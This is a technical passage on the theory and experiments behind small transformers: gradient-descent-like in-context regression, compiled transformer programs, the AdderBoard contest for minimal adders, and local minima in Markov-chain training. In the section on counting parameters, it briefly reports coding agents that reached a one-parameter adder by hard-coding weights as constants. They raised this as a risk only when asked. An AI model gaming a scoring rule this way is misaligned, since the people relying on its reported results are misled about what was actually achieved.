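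The last term is zero when $W_K$ and $W_Q$ copy $x$ and discard $y$, $W_V$ keeps only $y$ and multiplies it by $\eta$, and $h$ reads off that entry. In that case $u$ is exactly $\eta X^\top y$. So a best program exists here even though the weights can be any real numbers. Many weight settings are equally good, since doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_K$ leaves the output unchanged, but they all compute the same function.

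### The step size and the remaining error

The theorem expresses $\eta$ as a ratio of two averages. For standard normal inputs and coefficients we can calculate both. Write $A = X^\top X$, so that $X^\top y = Aw + X^\top \varepsilon$, and measure the error against the noise-free answer $w \cdot x_q$. For a step of size $\eta$, the expected squared error is

$$e(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \eta X^\top y - w \rVert^2 = d - 2\eta\, \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(A) + \eta^2 \left[ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2) + s\, \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(A) \right]$$

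where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average of $A$ is $nI$, so the average of $\mathrm{tr}(A)$ is $nd$. $A^2$ contains $n$ terms that pair an example with itself, each averaging $(d+2)I$, and $n(n-1)$ terms that pair two different examples, each averaging $I$. Together they come to $n(n+d+1)I$. Hence

$$e(\eta) = d - 2\eta\, nd + \eta^2\, nd\,(n+d+1+s)$$

This is a parabola in $\eta$, and its lowest point is at

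$$\eta = \frac{1}{n+d+1+s}, \qquad e = \frac{d\,(d+1+s)}{n+d+1+s}$$

Published results for $s = 0$ agree with both formulas. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the same optimal step size. So does *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025), where it appears as $n/(n+d+1)$ because the gradient is divided by $n$. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) gives a more general formula for the error, which reduces to $d(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ in this case.

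With one dimension and no noise, ridge regression divides $\sum x_i y_i$ by $\sum x_i^2$, while the best program always divides by $n+2$. Suppose $w = 3$ and there are two examples, with inputs 1 and 2, so $\sum x_i y_i = 15$. Ridge regression correctly estimates $w$ as $15/5 = 3$, and the best program estimates it as $15/4 = 3.75$. If the inputs are 0.5 and 1, the best program's estimate is 0.94. It overshoots when the inputs are large and undershoots when they are small, because its divisor is a fixed compromise over all possible sequences.

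With $d = 10$, $n = 20$ and no noise, the step size is $1/31$ and the error is $110/31$, or about 3.55. The Bayes-optimal error is zero, which ridge regression achieves, since 20 noiseless examples are more than enough to determine 10 coefficients. Always guessing zero gives an error of 10, so this machine can remove at most about 65% of that error.

| Examples ($d = 10$, no noise) | Best step size | Error of the best program | Bayes-optimal error |
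|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/16 | 6.88 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/21 | 5.24 | 0 |
| 20 | 1/31 | 3.55 | 0 |
| 50 | 1/61 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/111 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1/1011 | 0.11 | 0 |

The architecture gap is the difference between the last two columns. It is largest at 10 examples, when ridge regression can first determine $w$ completely, and then shrinks roughly as $1/n$. With many examples, $A$ is close to $n$ times the identity matrix, so dividing by a fixed number is nearly as good as inverting $A$.

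A gap remains when the examples are noisy. With noise variance $s = 1$ and 20 examples, the best program's error rises to 3.75. Ordinary least squares has an error of 1.11 and ridge regression does at least as well, so the gap is at least 2.64. If the noise variance is much larger than $n$ and $d$, the gap closes for a different reason: $sI$ dominates the matrix in the ridge formula, so ridge regression itself comes close to a single gradient step.

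### How the data shape the best program

Mahankali and colleagues also consider targets $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $f$ is a random nonlinear function. They assume that rotating the inputs or changing the sign of $f$ does not change the distribution of $f$. Neural networks of any depth and width qualify if the weights in their first and last layers are independent standard normal numbers. The best program is still one step of gradient descent for *linear* regression, and only the step size may differ. The layer cannot use the nonlinear structure as the Bayes-optimal predictor would, because its prediction is always linear in the query.

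That conclusion depends on the symmetry. If every sequence used the same $w$, with no noise, the layer could store $w$ in its matrix $M$ and predict a constant times $\sum y_i^2 \, (w \cdot x_q)$. With $d = 10$ and $n = 20$, its error would be 9% of the error from always guessing zero, compared with 35% for the best single gradient step.

The distribution of the inputs matters much more. If some input directions vary more than others, Ahn and colleagues show that the best layer takes a *preconditioned* step, meaning that it uses a different step size for each direction. With the same standard normal $w$ and no noise, a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ gets the step size

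$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{(n+1)\lambda_i + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

For instance, with 20 examples and two directions whose variances are 4 and 1, the step sizes are $1/89$ and $1/26$. These numbers are part of the trained weights, so the program is fitted to one input distribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the training sequences and the test sequence are all long, doubling every input in the test sequence makes the prediction about four times too large, while ordinary least squares would still be right.

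The program is also fitted to the number of examples, and its error at a different number depends heavily on whether the layer divides by that number. The layer in Mahankali and colleagues' proof adds up the examples, while the one Zhang and colleagues study also divides by their number. Both have the same best error when the number of examples is fixed. But with the best weights for 20 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, the layer that only adds has an error of 61 on 100 examples, about six times the error of always guessing zero. The layer that divides has an error of 1.72, and the best program for 100 examples would get 0.99.

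Training on varied inputs doesn't solve the problem, because no single set of step sizes suits them all. Zhang and colleagues consider sequences in which the variance of each input coordinate is drawn anew for every sequence from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Even with unlimited examples in each sequence, the best layer's predictions average a third of the correct value. A short calculation shows that the layer's squared error is a third of the error from guessing zero. The Bayes-optimal error is zero, so in this case the architecture gap remains however long the sequences are.

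### Whether training reaches the best program

The theorem about global minima does not imply that training finds one. Zhang and colleagues prove that *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, does find one when the data are noiseless. Their proof assumes that training starts in a particular way and follows the exact gradient of the population loss.

They merge the key and query matrices into one matrix, and merge the value and output matrices into another. At the start, all the relevant entries are zero except a single number $u$ and a $d \times d$ block $K$, and gradient flow keeps the others at zero. The prediction is then

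$$\hat y = u \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n y_i \, x_i^\top K x_q$$

The starting values are $u = c$ and $K = cP$. The matrix $P$ may be random, but it has to be positive semidefinite (it never reverses a vector's direction), and the squares of its entries must add up to one. For standard normal inputs, the scale $c$ has to satisfy

$$c^2 < \frac{2n}{(n+d+1)\sqrt d}$$

With $d = 10$ and $n = 20$, gradient flow converges to a global minimum if it starts with any positive $c$ below about 0.64. The training gap and the sample gap are then both zero, and the entire error of 3.55 is the architecture gap.

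The loss is not convex. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two best settings is also a best setting. Reversing the signs of both $u$ and $K$ leaves the prediction unchanged, so doing this to a best setting gives another one. At the midpoint between them, $u$ and $K$ are both zero and the network always predicts zero, which is not optimal.

With $d = 1$ it is easy to see why this does no harm. $K$ is then a single number $k$, and apart from a constant the loss is proportional to

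$$\tfrac12 \Gamma (uk)^2 - uk, \qquad \Gamma = 1 + \tfrac{2}{n}$$

The loss depends on $u$ and $k$ only through their product, and it is lowest wherever $uk = 1/\Gamma$. The gradient vanishes at only one other point, $u = k = 0$, which is a saddle point rather than a local minimum because increasing both numbers slightly lowers the loss. If $u$ and $k$ start out equal and positive, gradient flow keeps them equal and brings their product to $1/\Gamma$.

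This toy case also shows the purpose of the starting condition. If training starts from $u = c$ and $k = -c$, gradient flow converges to the saddle point. Almost any small change to these starting values would avoid this, and Zhang and colleagues' requirement on $P$ rules out starting values like these.

For larger $d$, Zhang and colleagues prove that along the whole path of training, the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed positive multiple of the excess loss (a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality*). Training therefore cannot stall above the minimum, and the excess loss shrinks at least exponentially. A similar result holds for their task with random variances, even though the global minimum is much worse there. They leave finite step sizes, random batches of data and more general starting points as open questions. A slightly different one-layer transformer can get trapped, as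 a later section describes.

The experiments came before these theorems. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights that make a linear attention layer perform one gradient step, and checked whether ordinary training would find them. They used 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and trained with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. For comparison, they tuned the step size of a single gradient step on 10,000 tasks.

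The trained layer had the same loss as the tuned gradient step and made almost identical predictions. Because different algorithms can make similar predictions, von Oswald and colleagues ran two more tests. They scaled the inputs beyond the training range, and the errors of the layer and the gradient step rose together. They also averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for scale, and the loss stayed the same. These results showed that training had found one particular program. Later proofs explain why training would find that program, although they assume normally distributed inputs, which these experiments did not use.

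### Other kinds of attention, more passes and more layers

A nonlinear function doesn't necessarily make the best program better. Ahn and colleagues also analyze a layer that applies ReLU to each attention score, so it ignores every example whose input points away from the query. They assume that one row of the weight matrix is zero. For standard normal inputs without noise, the best weights have the same form as before, with a step size of $1/(\tfrac{n-1}{2} + d + 2)$. Repeating the earlier calculation gives an error of

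$$e = \frac{d\,(2d+3)}{n+2d+3}$$

With $d = 10$ and $n = 20$ that is 5.35, compared with 3.55 for linear attention. The ReLU layer discards about half of its examples, even though every example is useful for this task.

These theorems do not cover softmax attention, which real language models use. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained softmax layers also resemble gradient descent, but less closely than linear ones. Zhang and colleagues trained full GPT-2-style transformers on regression in 20 dimensions. These transformers handled changes in the input distribution better than a linear layer did, especially after training on varied inputs, but still did worse than least squares when the inputs were much larger than in training. Their error also rose sharply when a sequence had more examples than any in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the learned position vectors cause this,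 since training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach.

The input format can also use up a layer. When von Oswald and colleagues put each $x$ and $y$ in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. The first layer had apparently learned to join each $x$ to its $y$. They could get this network to train only with softmax in the first layer. It is unclear whether better two-layer weights exist for this format.

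A single linear layer can do more when it is allowed more forward passes. Huang and colleagues train the network to output the coefficients $w$ themselves. In one pass, the best program again takes a single gradient step, and its error stays large when $n$ is about as large as $d$ (up to logarithmic factors). With chain of thought, the network outputs an estimate of $w$, reads it back in, and improves it with another step, repeating this until it recovers $w$ almost exactly. Huang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the setup, that gradient flow finds network weights that carry out this procedure. But they train the network on the correct estimate after every step, which gives it much more guidance than training only on final answers would.

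Adding layers has a similar effect, since each layer can take its own gradient step, though how much this helps depends on the number of examples. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a simplified network that applies the same linear attention layer several times, in the limit where $n$ and $d$ are both large. With standard normal inputs and no noise, gradient flow starting from zero reaches the best step size for the given depth. When there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the paper's formula implies that the error with one layer is $1/3$ of the error from guessing zero. With two layers it is $5/27$, or about 19%, and it goes to zero as depth grows.

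When there are very many examples per dimension and all sequences have the same input distribution, one layer is enough. If the directions of greatest input variation change from one sequence to the next, depth helps even with unlimited examples. Depth also helped in Bordelon and colleagues' experiments with softmax attention and Adam.

They also find that how a machine's weights are arranged can change the speed of training without changing the best loss. In their model with varying input directions, the part of the loss due to limited training time $t$ falls as $t^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}$ if training adjusts one combined matrix, where $\beta$ describes the data. If training adjusts the separate attention matrices from small initial values, this part falls as $t^{-5\beta/(5\beta+2)}$. For $\beta = 1$ the rates are $t^{-1/3}$ and $t^{-5/7}$, so after the same long training time this part of the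 loss would be much larger in the first version.

For deeper networks without these simplifications, the proofs are weaker. Ahn and colleagues find the global minimum for two linear layers, but only when the weights are restricted to a sparse, symmetric form. At that minimum, the network performs two gradient steps, with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, their results concern only *critical points*, where the gradient is zero, and these may be global minima, saddle points or poor local minima. Strictly, the proofs only show that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small among weights that perform a certain kind of preconditioned gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues also show that the loss can have several critical points.

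Experiments fill part of the gap. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several linear layers usually beat plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. These networks also transform the inputs between steps, which makes the remaining regression problem easier. Ahn and colleagues' less restricted critical points describe the same method. When they trained three-layer networks on noiseless regression in five dimensions, with weights restricted to the forms they had analyzed, the weights approached the predicted critical points and the loss fell almost to zero. Squared error cannot be negative, so these networks must be close to the best that three layers allow, although nobody has proved that the critical points are global minima.

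## Bounding the best program when it cannot be derived

For most tasks nobody can derive the best program, but one can still bound its loss from above and below, as with Ahn and colleagues' three-layer networks.

The first is easier to get, since any weights $\theta$ for the same machine provide one:

$$B \le L(\theta^*) \le L(\theta)$$

where $B$ is a proven lower bound. It makes no difference whether $\theta$ came from a training run, a person with a pencil or a language model. One usually has to estimate $L(\theta)$ from test examples, but this is rarely a problem. If a program makes no mistakes on 10,000 random examples, its error rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

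The lower bound is harder because it has to cover every setting of the weights. The Bayes-optimal loss is always a valid choice for $B$, but it doesn't account for the machine's limits. Sometimes we can get a tighter bound by counting bits. Suppose the task is to memorize the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, chosen by coin flips, and the machine has 20 weights of 8 bits each. There are $2^{160}$ programs and $2^{1000}$ possible lists of answers. A single program gets at least three quarters of the answers right on at most about $2^{811}$ of those lists, so all the programs together reach that score on at most about $2^{971}$, which is fewer than one list in 400 million. For almost every list, even the best program gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong. If the machine can use its 160 bits to store 160 answers and guess the rest, it gets about 42% wrong, so the best program's error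 rate is between 25% and about 42%.

Estimates of how many bits a language model stores per parameter rest on similar counting. Other lower bounds come from depth, as in Kim's theorem about formulas, or from precision, as in the one-bit thresholds of Chakrabarti and colleagues. A failed search does not prove a lower bound, because good weights may exist that no efficient method finds.

### Compiling a program into weights

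Setting weights by hand is laborious for all but the simplest tasks, so researchers have written compilers to do it. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues proposed RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which translates RASP programs into transformer weights. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later language and compiler that can also handle loops.

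An ALTA program keeps a set of named variables at each position of the input. The compiler gives each possible value of a variable its own entry in the position's vector, which is 1 if the variable currently has that value and 0 otherwise. Attention heads copy variables between positions. The feedforward network applies rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable to this", with one hidden unit for each rule. Tracr instead builds a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values. To check whether six letters form one of 1,000 known words, a full table needs about 309 million entries, while ALTA needs 1,000 rules.

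One ALTA program computes parity, meaning whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity, and only the first position starts marked as done. In every layer, an unfinished position whose left neighbor is done combines the neighbor's parity with its own and is then marked as done. For the input 1, 0, 1, the parities after two layers are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the number of ones is even. A string of $N$ bits takes $N-1$ layers, all with the same weights. Another program needs only one layer, in which an attention head counts the ones and the feedforward rules list whether each possible count is odd or even.

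The compiled versions of both programs were right on every test string, so the best programs for those machines have essentially no error. Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers in the ordinary way on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The trained transformers generalized to longer strings to some extent, but not to strings with more ones than appeared in training. They behaved like the counting program without its rules for larger counts.

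Whether this is a training gap depends on which string lengths the task includes. If it includes 40-bit strings, training on short strings produced a worse program than the compiler did. If it stops at 20 bits, a program that fails on longer strings can be just as good as one that handles them. The same question arises with SCAN, a benchmark in which models turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A compiled transformer solves all of it, using up to 512 layers. Trained transformers with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers did poorly on the harder test sets, which differ systematically from the training data.

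In a further parity experiment, Shaw and colleagues provided more guidance by training only the feedforward weights, with the compiled program's values at every layer as targets. When the program identified neighbors by relative position, the trained network worked at all the test lengths. Gradient descent could find those feedforward weights, but the compiler had already supplied the rest of the network.

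Compiled programs are limited as evidence. ALTA's transformers leave out layer normalization, which most real ones include, and the language cannot express probabilistic predictions, so it gives no useful bounds for tasks like predicting text. Compiled networks also tend not to be small. ALTA's program for addition needs $N+2$ layers for $N$-digit numbers, or 12 layers for ten digits, because it computes the whole sum in one forward pass. A single layer is enough if the network runs one pass per digit.

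### The smallest transformer that adds

Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard (2026), a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The contest grew out of an experiment in which he gave two coding agents the same prompt. Claude Code produced a trained network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people, many of them also using agents, soon reduced the parameter count much further.

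The network must have at least one self-attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, reading each digit back in before it writes the next. The code around it must be generic enough to run a different task if given different weights. Entrants can choose the input format, for example by putting the last digit first, provided the format is fixed and doesn't encode the answer. A script tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases. An entry counts as *trained* if a general-purpose learning algorithm sets the weights, and as *hand-coded* if the designer does.

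Entries are ranked by their number of distinct parameters. A weight that appears in two places counts once. Learned position vectors count, but fixed ones, such as sine waves, are free. These are some of the entries on the two lists in April 2026:

| Category | Parameters | Accuracy | Layers | Width | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | 10 | 100% | 1 | 2 | lokimorty |
| Hand-coded | 20 | 100% | 1 | 2 | yieldthought |
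| Hand-coded | 36 | 100% | 2 | 5 | alexlitz |
| Hand-coded | 66 | 100% | 1 | 4 | cosminscn |
| Trained | 62 | 100% | 1 | 3 | tbukic |
| Trained | 67 | 100% | 1 | 5 | evindor |
| Trained | 122 | 99.95% | 1 | 3 | staghado |
| Trained | 311 | 99.999% | 1 | 4 | rezabyt |
| Trained | 6,080 | 100% | 2 | 16 | anadim, with Claude Code |

The hand-coded record has since fallen. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports a 5-parameter adder that got all 10,010 test sums right. A language-model agent designed it in eight minutes from the rules alone. Ganesan gives the previous best as 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 counting a disputed entry.

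The lowest parameter count for a trained model appears to be 57, in *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026). Arseniy Zarechnev credits Claude, the language model, as coauthor. They published the 57-parameter model in March, but the April list still had their 67-parameter version, under Zarechnev's account name, evindor.

### How a hand-coded adder works

An adder has to line up the digits, add each pair and pass on the carries. The following design combines tricks that several entries use.

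Attention lines up the digits of the two numbers. If each number takes ten tokens and a plus sign separates them, the two digits in any place are 11 tokens apart. If the position vectors are points on a circle that repeat every 11 tokens, both digits have the same position vector, and a query that matches it gives each digit half of its attention. The head returns the average of the two digits, and doubling it gives their sum.

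For the carry, it helps to write the last digit first. Let $A$ be the sum of the two input digits in the place just finished, $s$ the digit that the network wrote there, $c$ the carry into that place and $c'$ the carry out of it. Then $s = A + c - 10c'$, so

$$A - s = 10c' - c$$

This is 9 or 10 if there is a carry out, and 0 or $-1$ if there isn't. The network can read off $A$ with a second attention head, and $s$ is the token it has just written. Two ReLU units then give the carry exactly:

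$$c' = \mathrm{ReLU}(A - s - 4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - s - 5)$$

To add $58 + 67$, the network writes the digits of the answer from right to left. It adds 8 and 7 to get 15 and writes 5. For the tens digit, it computes $15 - 5 = 10$, which indicates a carry, so it adds $5 + 6 + 1 = 12$ and writes 2. It then subtracts that 2 from $5 + 6 = 11$ to get 9, which also indicates a carry, so it writes 1 as the hundreds digit. The answer is 125.

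Each step also has to drop the ten from a sum like 12, which takes another threshold, and then choose among the ten digits. If the result is $r$, the network can give digit $d$ the score $2rd - d^2$, which is highest for the digit closest to $r$. For each $d$, the score is a multiple of $r$ plus a constant, so an ordinary output layer can compute it. Ganesan's 5-parameter adder also uses positions with period 11 and gets its carries from the digits already written. It detects the carries with a sigmoid, a smooth step function.

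*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes the 36-parameter entry, which works quite differently. Its attention weights shrink by a factor of ten from one position to the next, which gives the digits their place values, so a single activation holds the whole remaining sum. The network then writes the answer from the front, each time choosing the largest digit whose value in that place does not exceed what remains. Storing sums up to 19,999,999,998 exactly takes 35 bits. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant bits, so this network needs 64-bit numbers. Counting bits therefore rules out this design with 32-bit numbers, but it doesn't rule out every adder, because the digit-by-digit design never has to store the whole sum.

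### What counts as a parameter

The designer of the 36-parameter network notes that it has 95 parameters if every nonzero weight counts. The count of 36 excludes weights that merely copy a value. A later version in the code for *TinyAdder* has 9 parameters because it heavily reuses the same numbers and generates evenly spaced values with a built-in function. The designer admits that this version stretches the rules.

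In the session after the 5-parameter design, Ganesan's agents cut the parameter count to one in two and a half minutes by writing four of the weights into the code as constants. When asked what a reviewer might object to, they listed this as a risk, and Ganesan changed the scoring to count such constants as parameters.

A similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, closes part of this loophole by counting frozen parameters and most stored tables as well as trained weights. Besides its 57 parameters, MicroAdder has ten frozen numbers, four for the digit positions and six for the delimiters, so its count under those rules could be 67 or more.

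It also makes a lower bound on the number of parameters hard to state. The bit-counting argument worked for the list of random answers because nobody designed the machine around that list. Addition is a short rule that every entrant knows and can build, in large part or entirely, into the architecture. To prove that four parameters are too few, one would first have to specify which architectures and constants are allowed.

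### How MicroAdder learned to add

Long carries are the hardest part of addition and the rarest. A carry that starts in the lowest place and runs through the other nine occurs in about one in two billion random pairs. A network can therefore pass the contest's test without adding correctly in every case. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, sketches a design that looks only at the current place and the two below it, and expects it to be 99.5% accurate. That figure matches the share of correct digits, but the contest requires correct whole sums, and the design would get about 96% of those right. Looking at one more place would raise this to about 99.7%, enough to qualify, though the network would still get every longer carry wrong.

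MicroAdder got all 10,010 test sums right, including the edge cases. It has one layer with a single attention head and writes the sum's last digit first. Zarechnev and Claude started from another entrant's 242-parameter network and cut it down in twelve steps, often by looking for weights that were unused or nearly equal after training.

To save parameters, MicroAdder places the ten digits at equal intervals along a circle. This takes only a radius, a starting angle and a step, whereas a table of vectors would take 20 numbers. In the trained network, the digits cover an arc of about 69 degrees. The queries and keys share one matrix, and a single learned angle distinguishes them. Another matrix, of ten numbers, produces the attention values, forms the second half of the feedforward network and helps to choose the output digit. Zarechnev and Claude report that with this last change the network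 learned a different way to carry, using the digits it had already written.

The training data mattered as much as the architecture. At first, 30% of the examples were chosen for their carries, and the training program removed these whenever per-digit accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the program put them back, and the run could keep oscillating. About 1 in 10 random seeds succeeded with the 75-parameter version. Zarechnev and Claude then raised the share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. With this change, all 3 seeds tried succeeded at 74 parameters.

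That is a real improvement, but three successes in three tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. The result also doesn't cover the record itself, since the project's code repository, evindor's *MicroAdder*, lists three successful seeds for the 74-parameter version and only one for the 57-parameter version. The repository describes the write-up as a weekend project, not a real scientific paper.

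### What the gap between the records means

Papailiopoulos explains the gap between the two lists by noting that hand-coded networks do not have to be discoverable by gradient descent. Zarechnev and Claude quantify the gap. They take 36 to 40 parameters as the "representational floor", say that their network needs 1.43 times as many, and attribute the excess to not knowing the solution in advance.

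The trained adder has 57 parameters and the hand-coded one has 40, a ratio of $57/40$. The hand-coded adder proves that 40 parameters are enough, so 40 is an upper bound on the number needed, not a lower bound. The ratio rises to 5.7 with the 10-parameter entry and to 11.4 with Ganesan's 5-parameter entry, although nothing about training has changed.

The number of parameters needed for a trained adder is just as uncertain. According to AdderBoard's notes, several researchers saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but trained entries have since used less than a tenth as many. Similarly, in MicroAdder's history, sharing one set of normalization weights failed at width 6, with 61.5% accuracy, but worked at width 5. Zarechnev and Claude also found that a single hidden unit in the feedforward network failed, and they conclude that detecting carries requires two. However, the failed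 runs show only that training did not find a solution with one unit. Ganesan's sigmoid suggests that one may be enough, at least in another architecture.

Even if both records were final, their ratio would not measure a training gap. The 10-parameter network has width 2 and the 62-parameter network has width 3, and they represent digits and positions differently. The designers also chose their constants with different aims, since a hand-coded design only has to work once its weights are set, while a trained one also needs a loss that leads gradient descent to working weights. Some hand-coded designs would be very awkward to train. The 36-parameter adder's designer doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn it, because its huge output scores would make training unstable and hardly anyone trains with 64-bit numbers.

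Liu's figures have the same problem. Liu estimates that about 10 parameters should be enough for a network built from short convolutions, which combine neighboring tokens with fixed weights, and reports successfully training one with 181. Liu gives two plausible reasons for needing more: training has trouble finding weights in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, and ReLU units can get stuck at zero. But the 10-parameter network is only an estimate, and the trained one has two blocks with several channels, so the two figures describe different machines.

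### Comparing programs on the same machine

MicroAdder's failed seeds are better evidence of a training gap than the two records are. The successful seeds show that the 75-parameter machine can run a program with no errors on the test, so the other runs failed because of training rather than a limit of the machine. The later improvement, although it came with one parameter fewer, also suggests that a different choice of examples can help training find a program without making the machine more capable.

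A researcher could test whether training can discover a hand-coded adder by keeping its architecture and constants, replacing its free weights with random numbers, and training it from many seeds. The best program is at least as good as the hand-set weights, so if every run ended with a higher loss than theirs, that procedure would have a training gap. The comparison should use the same loss for both, because training minimizes cross-entropy while the contest scores exact answers. Starting some runs close to the hand-set weights would also show whether gradient descent stays there. With only 5 or 10 free weights, the researcher could map which starting points lead to a working adder. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for AdderBoard's hand-coded entries.

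Goworek and colleagues' Breakout experiment does compare programs within one machine, since the written weights and the trained weights ran in the same network. The closest test for a transformer concerns parity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to minimize description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the weights plus the number needed to write down the correct answers with the network's help. They compared training from random weights with training from weights produced by the ALTA compiler.

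| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the answers | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

From a random start, training missed a solution more than 3,000 times shorter than the one it found. The compiled weights prove that the shorter solution exists, so for this objective the shortfall comes from training. The gap nearly disappears if we count only prediction on the training set. The network trained on the ordinary loss got every training string right, with a total prediction loss of only 25 bits. It does worse than the compiled network on strings longer than those in the training set.

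Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler case, a two-layer network that only has to copy its input. Training from random starting weights failed there too. The method saves bits when the weights gather around a few distinct values, as they do in the hand-set solution, but during training the values merged into a single broad cluster. They suspect this merging is part of the problem and suggest trying optimizers that discourage it.

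## When training stops at a worse program: local minima and initialization

Shaw and colleagues showed that training had missed a far shorter program, but they could only suspect why. For one small transformer, the cause of such a failure is fully understood. The transformer can run the Bayes-optimal program for its task, so its architecture gap is zero. But for half of the task's possible settings, ordinary training ends at a program that ignores the input.

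The task is to predict the next symbol in a random string of zeros and ones. A 0 is followed by a 1 with probability $p$, and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability $q$. The next symbol depends only on the current one, so the string is a *Markov chain*. The values of $p$ and $q$ are the same for every string, so the network can store them in its weights. In the long run, a fraction $p/(p+q)$ of the symbols are ones. If $p+q$ is below 1, a 1 makes another 1 more likely than usual. If it is above 1, a 1 makes a 0 more likely than usual, and the symbols tend to alternate.

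The best program reads the current symbol and predicts the next one from $p$ or $q$. A worse program always gives a 1 the probability $p/(p+q)$. With $p = q = 0.9$, the best program has a loss of 0.325 nats per symbol. The worse one gives each symbol probability $1/2$, so its loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats.

The machine is a one-layer transformer with one attention head, a feedforward network and tied embedding and output weights. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for all $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1, some weights make this machine run the best program. It also proves that when $p+q$ exceeds 1, there is a local minimum at which the machine runs the worse program. *Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) works out which starting weights lead to each program.

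### Two numbers in place of all the weights

The trained networks were simple. In runs with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, attention contributed only about 1% of the vector at each position, and the remaining weights all lined up with a single direction. The predicted probabilities of a 1 after each symbol were 0.199 and 0.694, close to the correct values of 0.2 and 0.7.

Makkuva and colleagues therefore analyze networks of this form without attention. Two numbers then describe the network: the size of the embedding, $e$, and the strength of the feedforward network, $w$. A negative $w$ means the feedforward network counteracts its input. The output layer also has a constant, which they assume always has its best value.

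The network computes a score and converts it into the probability of a 1. Only one feature of the score matters, namely how much higher it is after a 1 than after a 0:

$$\Delta = e^2\,(1 + 2w|w|)$$

The first part, $e^2$, comes from the embedding passing straight through the layer to the output. It can never be negative because the embedding and output use the same weights, so $e$ is multiplied by itself. On its own, this direct path can only make a 1 more likely after a 1. The second part comes from the feedforward network and has the same sign as $w$.

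For the predictions to be correct, the difference must be

$$e^2\,(1 + 2w|w|) = \log \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}$$

This equation describes a curve in the plane of $e$ and $w$, and every point on it is a global minimum. When $p+q$ is below 1, the right-hand side is positive, and the direct path alone can produce it. When $p+q$ is above 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the bracket must also be negative, which requires $w$ to be below $-1/\sqrt2$, or about $-0.71$. For example, with $p = q = 0.9$, the right-hand side is $\log(1/81)$, or about $-4.39$, which gives $e = 2.10$ at $w = -1$ and $e = 0.79$ at $w = -2$.

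The worse program lies on the line $e = 0$, where the score doesn't depend on the input. The gradient is zero everywhere on this line, but only some of its points are local minima, depending on $w$. If $p+q > 1$ and $w > -0.71$, a small nonzero $e$ makes $\Delta$ slightly positive when it should be negative, so the loss rises and the point is a local minimum. If $w < -0.71$, a small nonzero $e$ makes $\Delta$ negative and the loss falls. The point at $w = -0.71$ is a saddle. When $p+q < 1$, the local minima are instead the points with $w < -0.71$, and the loss falls next to the points with $w > -0.71$.

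### Where each run ends

The set of starting weights from which training ends at a given solution is the solution's *basin*. For most networks nobody can work out the basins, but here gradient flow follows curves with a simple formula. The loss $L$ depends on $e$ and $w$ only through $\Delta$, so its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e} = L'(\Delta) \cdot 2e\,(1+2w|w|), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = L'(\Delta) \cdot 4e^2|w|$$

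Dividing one by the other removes $L'(\Delta)$, the only factor that involves $p$ and $q$. This leaves an equation for the path itself:

$$2e\,\frac{de}{dw} = \frac{1}{|w|} + 2w$$

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

$$e^2 - w^2 - \mathrm{sign}(w)\log|w|$$

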